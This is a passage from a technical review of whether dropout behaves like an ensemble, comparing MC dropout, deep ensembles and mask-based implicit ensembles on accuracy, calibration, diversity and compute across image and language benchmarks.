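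In the control, however, distillation improved the members of the deep ensemble by about the same amount, but the ensemble itself hardly improved because its members also became more alike. With equally accurate members, the ensemble spread over several basins was ahead by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the original gaps of 2.2 and 3.0.

On this evidence, diversity does not require separate basins, but separate basins still seem to provide more of it. They are also the only practical way so far to get the full benefit, since the distilled version requires training a deep ensemble first. The results were weaker for small vision transformers trained from scratch, where distillation raised the single-basin ensemble from 57.8% to 58.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 59.9% for the deep ensemble, and from 39.5% to 42.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 44.1%.

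Lion and colleagues argue that their results don't contradict those of Fort and colleagues, who started sampling from a fully trained network. Lion and colleagues started from an early checkpoint and then trained each member separately for at least 100 more passes through the data. Dropout is closer to Fort and colleagues' sampling in this respect, since its subnetworks never train separately.

Another of Lion and colleagues' baselines shows that sharing even more of the training lowers accuracy. They trained one network to the end, kept training it with a constant step size, and saved five checkpoints at long intervals. The ensemble of these checkpoints reached 94.00% on CIFAR-10, 74.95% on CIFAR-100 and 58.36% on Tiny ImageNet, below the constrained ensemble on all three datasets.

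### Shared starting weights and shared updates

Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the examples separately to find out what makes the members of a deep ensemble differ. Both added diversity, but the starting weights added more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the same kind of test for language models with 300 million parameters, in groups of five. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, but the data order helped more. Both studies imply that networks can start from identical weights and still become useful ensemble members.

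In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a residual network, disturbed the copy slightly, and trained both on CIFAR-10 with the same examples in the same order. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different basins. The same disturbances had a much smaller effect when they came just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the scale of the starting weights produced a barrier between the two networks. Reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

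Identical starting weights therefore do little to keep networks alike. Sharing the early updates is what keeps them alike, which fits Lion and colleagues' finding that copies split after a few passes stay in one basin. This similarity is hard to undo later. Fort and colleagues tested a method that periodically raises the step size so that a single run can move from one solution to another. Networks from three such cycles were still less diverse than separately initialised ones on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

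Weight sharing is a serious problem for the strong form of the ensemble claim. Small differences between networks grow only if each network keeps the results of its own updates, and dropout's subnetworks can't do this because they share weights. Their masks differ from the first step, which would be more than enough to produce different solutions if the networks were separate.

### Measurements in transformers

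The comparison changes for transformers, because separately trained language models may be more alike the larger they are. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the predicted next-word probabilities of such models were. The models became similar early in training and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. If the trend continues, separate training will provide less diversity in larger models, at least on common words, where the models agreed most.

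Most transformer users, though, fine-tune a pretrained model on a specific task rather than train one from scratch. Ensemble members made this way share all of their pretraining. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), they tend to settle in the same basin, which limits their diversity. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were generally far more stable than new ones, but language models were less predictable. For a BERT model on two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They also found that ensembles were generally better when their members had more dissimilar internal representations, but not for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

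Distance between weights is an especially poor guide to how differently fine-tuned models predict. Many of these models use adapters, small sets of new weights added to a frozen pretrained network. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters trained from 15 random seeds. The weight changes of any two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934. Averaging over seeds gave almost no gain, but changing the pretrained network helped.

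Members with their own adapters can still be more diverse than fully fine-tuned copies. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) trained 16 members on images of skin lesions. Members with separate, randomly initialised adapters disagreed more than fully fine-tuned members, because the latter stayed close to the pretrained weights. Sharing more weights therefore does not always make members more alike.

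How differently the members predict also depends on how much their own parameters can change. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into directions and their strengths. All members share the directions, but each learns its own strengths. In one run on CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, the members' Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.110 for separately fine-tuned models, although accuracy was similar, at 85.8% and 85.1%. On unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10, the divergences were 0.026 and 0.354.

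Despite this, the two ensembles were about equally good at separating familiar from unfamiliar images by their members' disagreement. The separation depended on how much the divergence rose on unfamiliar inputs, and it more than tripled in both. A small divergence is therefore weak evidence that an implicit ensemble's uncertainty estimates are useless, as long as it rises on such inputs. The flatness of MC dropout's variance in the 2025 regression tests is more worrying than its size.

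Turkoglu and colleagues also varied how far apart the members started in a test on flower photographs. Members with identical starting values stayed identical, and the ensemble was 90.8% accurate. Changing the starting values by 0.1% raised accuracy to 94.6% and increased the divergence between members from zero to 0.039. Changing them by 10% increased the divergence to 0.106 but cut accuracy to 76.3%, the same trade-off as in Fort and colleagues' plot.

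There are few measurements of how much predictions differ between dropout masks in recent transformers. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, fine-tuned a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to mark the words in an image description that the image does not support. With dropout left on in the adapters, ten passes disagreed on only 0.17% of the labels at a dropout rate of 0.1, and on 0.76% at a rate of 0.5. The same model disagreed with a model about a hundred times larger on 28.9% of the labels.

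That contrast exaggerates the gap between dropout and a deep ensemble. The larger model had a different task, was not fine-tuned, and was much less accurate on these data, so many of the disagreements were its errors. The masks also affected only the adapters, which limited how much they could change the output. Masking a whole transformer has larger effects, but they are often harmful. Leaving dropout on at test time lowered accuracy in ten of the 19 models in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026). The largest drop was in a question-answering model, from 73.5% to 49.7%.

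## Benchmarks against deep ensembles and against one larger network

Applying different masks to one network usually gives less varied predictions than training several networks separately. Accuracy, negative log-likelihood (NLL), calibration and how well a model flags inputs unlike its training data show how much this matters in practice. On most benchmarks, a deep ensemble does best on these measures, and MC dropout falls between the ensemble and a single network. Part of the ensemble's lead could come from size, since it has several times as many parameters as one of its members.

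### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared MC dropout, deep ensembles and several other methods on image, text and advertising data. They focused mainly on dataset shift, where a model's inputs in use differ from its training data. For images, they created shift by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Each deep ensemble had ten networks, and MC dropout averaged 128 masks per prediction on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

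On both datasets, deep ensembles were the most accurate under shift and had the lowest ECE when the distortion was strong. MC dropout came next among the main methods and consistently beat temperature scaling. A tuned temperature gave a single network good calibration on ordinary test images, but calibration got worse as the distortion increased. The first five networks gave most of an ensemble's benefit, although going up to 50 still helped.

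The ranking varied with the dataset and the amount of shift. On MNIST, a method that learns a probability distribution over the weights gave much better probabilities than dropout or ensembles under heavy distortion, though it was hard to train on larger datasets. On 37 million examples of advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the categorical inputs with random values. Deep ensembles did best at most levels of shift, but MC dropout had the better Brier score once more than 60% of the values were random. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

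### A controlled comparison from 2026

Zamyatin and colleagues ran a smaller version of this benchmark in 2026. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes through the data, averaged four predictions for both the deep ensemble and MC dropout, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They tested the models on ordinary test images, the same images at the strongest level of distortion, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

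| Test | Single network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 3.4% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, divergence between members | – | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Distorted images, accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Distorted images, NLL | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Distorted images, divergence | – | 0.088 | 0.176 |
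| House numbers, share accepted as familiar | 31.8% | 32.4% | 19.9% |
| House numbers, divergence | – | 0.122 | 0.277 |

The "share accepted" row uses the confidence threshold at which a model accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, so a lower share is better.

MC dropout closed about a third of the NLL gap between the single network and the deep ensemble on ordinary images, and more than half of it on distorted ones. It was no better than a single network at rejecting house numbers. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence was 59% of the deep ensemble's on ordinary images, 50% on distorted images and 44% on house numbers. Relative to the ensemble's members, its members therefore differed least on house numbers, where disagreement is most useful. This would be expected if the masks all sample one basin.

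The set-up probably understates what dropout can do, because Zamyatin and colleagues trained the network without dropout and used it only in testing, at a drop rate of 0.1. The masked subnetworks were therefore never trained to work without the missing units, which may explain why MC dropout lost half a point of accuracy on ordinary images. The results are better evidence about adding random masks to an existing network without retraining it than about networks trained with masks.

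Using only four masks matters less. In *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) work out how the NLL of an average falls as the number of members n grows. For one example, if the members' probabilities for the correct class are independent draws with mean μ and variance σ², then approximately

NLL(n) = −ln μ + σ² / (2μ²n)

Random masks on a trained network are independent draws, so the formula applies to them too. For an image with μ = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the second term is 0.031 with one mask, 0.008 with four and 0.0002 with 128. For a harder image, with μ = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term is still 0.031 with four masks. More masks would have helped a little, mostly on hard images, but they cannot reduce the first term, which depends on the trained weights and the drop rate.

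The NLL figures were also computed without tuning the temperature. Lobacheva and colleagues argue that models should be compared on NLL only after tuning each one's temperature, because otherwise the ranking can be arbitrary. MC dropout made the predictions less confident (their average entropy rose from 0.073 to 0.120), and Melis and colleagues had found that a temperature could reproduce most of the benefit of this kind of smoothing in language models. But a temperature can't change which class a model predicts, so tuning it would not remove the deep ensemble's extra point of accuracy.

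### An ensemble in name only

BatchEnsemble did worse than MC dropout in the same comparison. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) had presented the method as competitive with ordinary ensembles, while needing only a third of their time and memory at test time with four members. In Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, its divergence was 0.008 on distorted images and 0.010 on house numbers, less than a tenth of MC dropout's on both. They also trained a small network on MNIST and found that the members' weights pointed in almost the same direction and their predictions hardly ever disagreed.

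One likely reason is that rescaling the rows and columns of one shared matrix lets four members reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights that four separate networks can reach. Even that small part could contain four quite different predictors, though, so the measurements are better evidence. Zamyatin and colleagues also tried letting members rescale individual convolution kernels. This raised divergence on distorted images to 0.039 and improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 93.1%.

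Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the training data. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from this extra capacity, but have not repeated their measurements at that scale.

### Two tasks outside image classification

MC dropout can outperform deep ensembles on some tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares a ten-network ensemble with a form of MC dropout that learns its drop rates from the data, using networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. The ensemble gave better point predictions, but its uncertainty intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. The MC dropout intervals achieved full coverage with a tenth as much training.

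Intervals with full coverage can still be wider than necessary. The designs also varied in only two ways, and more variety might have made the ensemble's members differ more. Still, the result shows that separately trained networks can agree with one another and all be wrong.

Diffusion models are a harder case for both methods. An ensemble of them averages the members' predictions at every denoising step. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, averaging five separately trained models on CIFAR-10 reduced the training loss from 0.0284 to 0.0280 but made the images slightly worse. The ensemble's Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, was 4.98, compared with 4.79 for the average member and 4.65 for the best.

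MC dropout with up to 20 masks did no better than the deep ensemble and often did worse. Its best FID was 5.85, compared with 4.83 for the same model with dropout switched off, and its training loss also rose slightly. Because the trained model was the same, the difference comes entirely from how it makes predictions. This agrees with the earlier MNIST result, in which the scaled network beat the average over its masks.

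Ensembling helped less as the members trained for more steps and improved, and eventually it made results worse.

### Whether disagreement carries extra information

In Zamyatin and colleagues' results, methods with more diverse members generally had better NLL. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether diversity produces good uncertainty estimates and found little evidence that it does.

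They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over the classes. U is zero when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For any ensemble,

U of the ensemble = average U of the members + variance among the members

Suppose there are two classes, and one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33. The ensemble gives the first class a probability of 0.75, which has an uncertainty of 0.375. This exceeds the average by 0.045, which is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over both classes.

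Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones because each member was already less sure of the shifted images. They tested ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. At any given level of average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. If disagreement carried information that a single network lacks, the variance should have been higher on the shifted images even at equal average uncertainty.

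A few combinations of network and synthetic distortion did show a sizeable difference, but with no consistent pattern. Abe and colleagues also ran the test on a Gaussian process, a model that allows exact Bayesian inference. Its variance was clearly higher on unfamiliar inputs at the same level of noise, so the test can detect the effect when it exists.

### One larger network in place of an ensemble

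The same paper compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of the same depth. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as expected between two ensembles or two single networks of similar quality.

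To test robustness, Abe and colleagues used an earlier finding that a network's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost exactly. An unusually robust ensemble would do better under shift than this relationship predicts. Across hundreds of models, the ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for error rate, NLL and Brier score. MC dropout did too, although the evidence comes from only five models. The exception was ECE, where ensembles did somewhat better than the trend on CIFAR-10.1, but ECE on familiar data is a poor predictor of ECE under shift.

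These results weaken a common argument for interpreting dropout as an ensemble. If MC dropout does better than a single network under distribution shift, that doesn't necessarily show that it averages over different solutions, because any change that improved the network on familiar data would probably also help under shift.

Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the number of filters in their single networks and dropout networks to check whether ensembles did well simply because they were larger. The bigger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong shift. This result is compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding, although it seems to point the other way, because Abe and colleagues compare an ensemble with a larger network that matches it on familiar data, and doubling the filters does not guarantee such a match. It shows, however, that adding parameters is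 not a reliable way to get an ensemble's benefits. Abe and colleagues accept this, and still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve an existing model, since training one network to match them can be difficult.

### Why more disagreement can hurt

Another way to test the value of diversity is to train for it. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets with objectives that either rewarded or penalised disagreement. One of the four objectives is, for a strength g,

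Loss = average member loss − g × (average member loss − ensemble loss)

At g = 0 the members train independently. At g = 1 the loss is computed on the ensemble's prediction. Jeffares and colleagues found this joint training harmful, and dropout boosting approximates the same objective with a geometric mean. Negative values of g push the members to agree.

Classical ensemble theory suggests that rewarding disagreement between ensemble members improves accuracy, and for small networks it did in 73% of 86 cases. For large networks it reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 cases and made no significant difference in another 29%. Penalising disagreement maintained or improved the accuracy of 74% of the large-network ensembles. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks had the following accuracy.

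| Strength of the reward for disagreement (g) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.16% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0 (independent training) | 71.49% |
| −0.1 (disagreement penalised) | 71.37% |

This happens because large classifiers are right and confident about most images. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, for an NLL of 0.01. They can only disagree if at least one becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.89 and the NLL rises to 0.11. The other members cannot make up for this, since a probability cannot exceed 1. If all four instead give the correct class 0.4, two could move to 0.2 and two to 0.6 without changing the average. Images like this are much more common for small networks.

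Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement produced the most disagreement on test images that an ordinary ensemble would mostly have classified correctly. The reward would still work if it affected only the images that the ensemble gets wrong. Two other results support the explanation. Large regression networks, whose outputs have no upper limit, benefited from the reward, and classifiers trained with a loss that discourages extreme confidence suffered less from it.

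Abe and colleagues increased diversity without making the members worse by combining networks with different architectures but similar performance into more than 1,000 ensembles of four. These mixed ensembles were usually slightly better than single-architecture ensembles with equally good members. Using better members helped much more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions.

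More diverse members still make a better ensemble when they are equally accurate. But dropout makes its members more diverse by shrinking them, which also makes them less accurate, and for a large classifier the lost accuracy usually outweighs the gain from diversity.

### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

A single network may need more or fewer parameters than an ensemble to match its performance. Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and compared putting them all in one network with dividing them among several. They tested two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varied the width from far below to far above the usual size, and tuned weight decay and dropout separately for each width. They measured NLL with a tuned temperature.

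Across a wide range of total parameter counts, several medium-sized networks did better than one large network with the same total, and the best number of networks was usually much higher than one. This was also true for accuracy, and even when the total was smaller than one network of the usual size. Splitting the parameters among a few networks made training and testing only moderately slower than with the single wide network.

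This result is consistent with the 2022 comparison by Abe and colleagues, who compared models with equal performance and let their parameter counts differ. Together, the two results suggest that a single network can often match an ensemble but may need more parameters. Lobacheva and colleagues used small images and convolutional networks, so the best split for a large transformer could be quite different.

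Their finding does not carry over to ordinary dropout, whose subnetworks share the same weights. Dividing the parameters between subnetworks would require masks that give each one its own weights.

Lobacheva and colleagues also noticed that large networks gained less from ensembling than small ones. They thought the cause might be too little regularisation, since the effect was stronger when they removed all regularisation, but they mentioned that wider networks may instead be less diverse.

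### Disagreement in wide networks

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first posted in 2024, proposes a reason for the lower diversity. Suppose one trains many networks, divides them into groups, and averages the predictions within each group. As the groups get larger, their averages approach the same limit, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The individual networks are as diverse as before, but averaging hides their differences. Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using groupings that ranged from 24 groups of one network to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less, and their disagreement was less useful for detecting house-number images.

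The hypothesis is that something similar happens inside a wide network. Each layer sums over many units, and this sum may act like an average over many smaller predictors. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

Kirsch trained groups of ten simple networks on MNIST at several widths. From the narrowest networks to ones 128 times as wide, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence fell from 0.040 to 0.010 on the test digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on images of clothing, which the networks had not seen in training. Accuracy rose only from 98.0% to 98.5%. Despite being smaller, the divergence in the widest networks separated clothing from digits slightly better. A random clothing image had a higher divergence than a random digit 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the narrowest networks.

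In the experiment most relevant to masks, Kirsch took one trained network, 64 times the base width, and kept its weights fixed while searching for ten masks over its units that kept the training loss low and made the ten subnetworks disagree as much as possible. The subnetworks' average divergence was 0.015 on digits and 0.086 on clothing, against 0.010 and 0.114 for ten separately trained networks of the full width. Their accuracy was 98.2%, against 98.6% for the full-width networks.

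One trained network can therefore contain subnetworks that differ about as much as separately trained networks do, at least on a task as easy as MNIST. This is stronger support for the ensemble description than random masks have provided. However, the search rewarded disagreement, so it shows only that such subnetworks exist. A very wide network has so many subnetworks that a search could probably find diverse ones whether or not the network computes their average. The ten subnetworks were also no better than the original network at detecting clothing images, at 83.8% against 84.3%, when both used the entropy of their predictions.

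Kirsch accepts that the evidence fits implicit ensembling but does not prove it. Another possible explanation is that very wide networks approach a theoretical limit in which every random start leads to the same function, so the members would agree.

### What each method costs

A network with dropout and weight scaling needs one training run, one set of weights and one pass per prediction. MC dropout also needs one training run and one set of weights, but each prediction takes a pass for every mask. A deep ensemble needs a separate training run, set of weights and pass per prediction for each member.

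| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout | 1 | 1 | one per mask (4 for Zamyatin and colleagues, 128 for Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M | M | M (usually 4 to 10) |

In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, the single network and MC dropout each had 11.2 million parameters, and the ensemble of four had 44.7 million. Training and evaluation together took 15 minutes for the single network, 18 for MC dropout and 75 for the ensemble. The single network and MC dropout trained in the same way, so the extra three minutes were presumably spent on the repeated passes. BatchEnsemble had almost no extra parameters but took 61 minutes, because every member had to process every training example. Srivastava and colleagues found that training with dropout typically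 took two to three times as long as ordinary training.

Wen and colleagues describe implicit ensembles as generally requiring no extra computation in training or testing. At test time this holds for weight scaling, but MC dropout can easily require the most computation of the three methods. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that MC dropout often needs more samples than methods that use more computation in training.

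Whether MC dropout or a deep ensemble takes less compute depends on how many predictions the model will make. Compared with an ensemble of five networks, MC dropout with 128 masks saves four training runs but needs 123 more passes for every prediction. Training a network for 75 epochs on 50,000 images takes 3.75 million training steps on single images. Each step takes about as much compute as three prediction passes, since computing the gradient takes roughly twice as much as running the network. The four extra training runs therefore equal about 45 million prediction passes, and the ensemble takes less compute overall after about 370,000 predictions. With five masks instead of 128, MC dropout always takes less compute.

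On a small device, memory can matter more than computation. MC dropout has a clear advantage there because it stores one set of weights however many masks it uses. A deep ensemble need not take longer to train than a single network if there is enough hardware to train its members in parallel.

The extra passes of MC dropout take almost no compute if only the input to the last layer is masked, because the rest of the network then runs only once. Ovadia and colleagues tested this method on image classifiers and found that it did worse under dataset shift than a single network without dropout.

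## Giving each member its own fixed subnetwork

Dropout's subnetworks usually make more similar predictions than separately trained networks do, but the benchmarks don't show why. The two likely causes are that the subnetworks share many of their weights and that none is trained separately. Methods that give each ensemble member its own fixed subnetwork change one or both of these conditions, so comparing the methods gives some evidence about which condition matters.

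### A few masks with adjustable overlap

Masksembles replaces dropout's constantly changing masks with a small fixed set. Durasov and colleagues propose it in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* to avoid dropout's correlated predictions, which they attribute to training every possible combination of units. It builds each layer's masks from three settings: the number of masks N, the number of units M that each mask keeps, and a scale S of at least 1.

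1. Make N lists of M × S zeros.
2. In each list, change M randomly chosen zeros to ones.
3. Delete the positions that no mask uses, and give the layer one unit for each position that remains.

During training, each example gets one of the N masks at random. At test time, the network runs once with each mask, and the method averages the predictions.

The overlap of two masks is the number of units that both keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Each mask keeps M of the M × S positions, so a unit in one mask is also in another with probability 1/S. Two masks therefore share about M/S units and use 2M − M/S between them, which gives

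Overlap = (M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1/(2S − 1)

With M = 100 and S = 2, two masks share about 50 of the 150 units they use, an overlap of one third.

At S = 1 all the masks are the same, and the method trains one ordinary network. As S grows, the masks share fewer units and the members approach separate networks. If the number of masks N grows instead, each mask appears less often, and the method approaches dropout with a keep probability of 1/S. Four masks with S = 2 therefore overlap about as much as dropout masks with a keep probability of 0.5. But the network trains with each of the four masks on about a quarter of the examples in every epoch, whereas a particular dropout mask almost never recurs.

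On CIFAR-10, with four masks and a 16-layer wide residual network, Masksembles reached 92% accuracy and an ECE of 1%, the same as a deep ensemble of four networks. MC dropout reached 90% accuracy with the same ECE, and a single network reached 89% with an ECE of 6%. Masksembles had 2.3 times as many parameters as a single network and trained in 16 minutes, while the deep ensemble had four times as many and took 40 minutes. On ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues kept the total size equal to that of a single 50-layer residual network, so a lower overlap meant smaller members.

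| Method (ImageNet) | Overlap | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 71% | 7% | 50 hours |
| MC dropout | – | 69% | 3% | 80 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.7 | 72% | 3% | 55 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.3 | 71% | 2% | 60 hours |
| Masksembles | 0.2 | 70% | 2% | 70 hours |
| Deep ensemble of four | 0 | 74% | 2% | 200 hours |

Lower overlap slightly improved calibration but reduced accuracy, and even the most accurate version was 2 points behind the deep ensemble.

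Other researchers have found larger losses of accuracy. In *Ex uno plures*, Masksembles on a wide residual network scored 76.7% on CIFAR-100, against 79.8% for a single network, although its ECE was much better (1.5% against 8.6%). In *Virtual neural networks*, Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) applied Masksembles to a residual network with only 270,000 parameters, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 83.2%. A network that small probably has no spare capacity for several members.

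Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, see this as a general drawback of dividing a network among its members. The division fixes the amount of diversity in advance and takes capacity away from each member. In their method, the members share all the main weights, and each has its own factors between 0 and 1 that scale the features in the normalisation layers. All members train on the same data with the same loss, which gives them no incentive to differ, so Suteu and Şerban add a penalty with an adjustable temperature. At a low temperature a single member uses each feature, and at a high temperature all the members use it. Changing the temperature traded accuracy against calibration, much as changing the overlap did in Masksembles.

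### Orthogonal dropout, step by step

Masksembles with a few overlapping masks still trains its members jointly, because they update shared weights. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu removed the overlap with orthogonal dropout, which divides the weights of one network among five subnetworks, each with 20% of the weights. The masks apply to individual weights rather than units. In the simplest version, the division is random, and each subnetwork trains separately with its own normalisation layers.

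A random fifth of the weights may make a weak classifier, so the full method also chooses which weights each subnetwork gets. It builds the subnetworks one after another:

1. Pre-train all the weights that no earlier subnetwork has claimed.
2. Freeze these weights and give each one a score, which starts out proportional to the weight's size. On every pass, use only the weights with the highest scores, and adjust the scores by gradient descent. Keeping or dropping a weight is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so the algorithm computes the gradient as if the cutoff were not there.
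3. Keep the top-scoring weights as the new subnetwork, and fine-tune them alone.
4. Set these weights aside and return to step 1 with the rest.

The third subnetwork can be drawn from only 60% of the weights, and the fifth consists of whatever is left. On most datasets the later subnetworks were less accurate, but including them still improved the ensemble.

The last component is the final layer, a classifier with frozen random weights that all five subnetworks share. Sharing this layer doesn't connect the members' training, because no member can change its weights.

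Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu added these components one at a time to an 18-layer residual network. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100, with 30 masks for MC dropout and five members for every other method. The gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus the average member's.

| Method | Average member | Ensemble | Gain | NLL | ECE | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 71.3% | 73.3% | 2.0 | 1.11 | 9.0% | 0.776 |
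| Non-overlapping random masks | 71.4% | 75.1% | 3.7 | 0.977 | 4.6% | 0.655 |
| + optimised masks | 72.3% | 76.3% | 4.0 | 0.935 | 3.3% | 0.648 |
| + frozen classifier | 73.7% | 77.7% | 4.0 | 0.864 | 1.9% | 0.638 |
| Deep ensemble | 72.7% | 76.7% | 4.0 | 0.921 | 3.8% | 0.652 |
| Deep ensemble, frozen classifier | 74.1% | 77.8% | 3.7 | 0.858 | 2.2% | 0.645 |

Replacing dropout with non-overlapping random masks hardly changed the average member's accuracy, but it reduced inter-rater agreement to the level of a deep ensemble. The ensemble's 1.8-point improvement therefore comes almost entirely from more varied predictions, which is good evidence that low diversity was limiting MC dropout on this task.

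Optimising the masks and freezing the classifier each made the members more accurate but left the gain from averaging almost unchanged. Freezing the classifier helped the deep ensemble by a similar amount, so it is a regularisation trick that has little to do with subnetworks. The fair comparison is therefore between 77.7% and 77.8%, which means orthogonal dropout only matched the deep ensemble. It did beat the deep ensemble on two harder datasets, scoring 61.4% against 55.6% on a set of bird photographs with only about 6,000 training images. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu suggest that removing weights is a useful regulariser when data are scarce.

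The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable to diversity. Non-overlapping random masks reduced inter-rater agreement from 0.708 to 0.597, but the ensemble's accuracy went from 94.4% to 94.3%. It is unclear how much NLL improved. The reported drop is from 0.287 to 0.188, but the paper's main results list an NLL of 0.191 for MC dropout on the same task, which would leave almost no improvement.

Orthogonal dropout stores five subnetworks in the space of one network, plus some masks and normalisation layers, but with the settings given for residual networks it takes longer to train than a deep ensemble. Each subnetwork got 200 epochs of pre-training, 20 of mask optimisation and 200 of fine-tuning. That makes 2,100 epochs for all five, compared with 1,000 for five separate networks and 200 for MC dropout. Some of the improvement from optimised masks may come from this extra training. Each prediction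 also takes five passes, one per subnetwork.

### Overlap or joint training?

The 1.8-point improvement on CIFAR-100 may partly reflect changes other than removing overlap. The subnetworks are much smaller than dropout's, their masks stay fixed, and each has its own normalisation layers and trains separately. Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu attribute dropout's low diversity to parameter sharing, joint training or both, and their experiment can't distinguish between these.

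No experiment inside a single network could completely separate the effect of overlap between subnetworks from the effect of training them together. If two subnetworks share no weights and each has its own loss, a training step for one can't affect the other, so removing the overlap also makes their training separate. Overlapping subnetworks can train separately only if each gets its own copy of the shared weights, and then they no longer overlap.

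Joint training can also mean only that the members train at the same time, which seems harmless. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) run several subnetworks side by side in one network, using grouped convolutions, which split a layer's channels into groups that exchange no information. Four members, each half as wide as the original network, have as many weights in total as the original, and further grouping inside each member reduces that number.

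On CIFAR-10, a Packed-Ensemble built from a 50-layer residual network had an accuracy of 95.9% and an NLL of 0.137, against 96.0% and 0.136 for a deep ensemble of four networks. It had 14.6 million parameters instead of 94.1 million and needed about a fifth of the computation per prediction. With an 18-layer network, it was less accurate than the deep ensemble (94.3% against 95.1%). Laurent and colleagues also found that showing all members the same images at the same time did no harm, so different random starting weights were enough to make the members useful.

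Keeping the members fixed does not guarantee that they are diverse either. BatchEnsemble's members are fixed, but they made almost identical predictions in Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, probably because they all update the same large weight matrix.

### Children of one trained network

If each member has its own copy of the weights, the masks can overlap while the members still train separately. Whitaker (2023), in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, trains one parent network, copies it several times, removes a different random half of the weights from each copy and briefly trains each copy separately. The masks can come in complementary pairs, where one copy keeps exactly the weights removed from the other.

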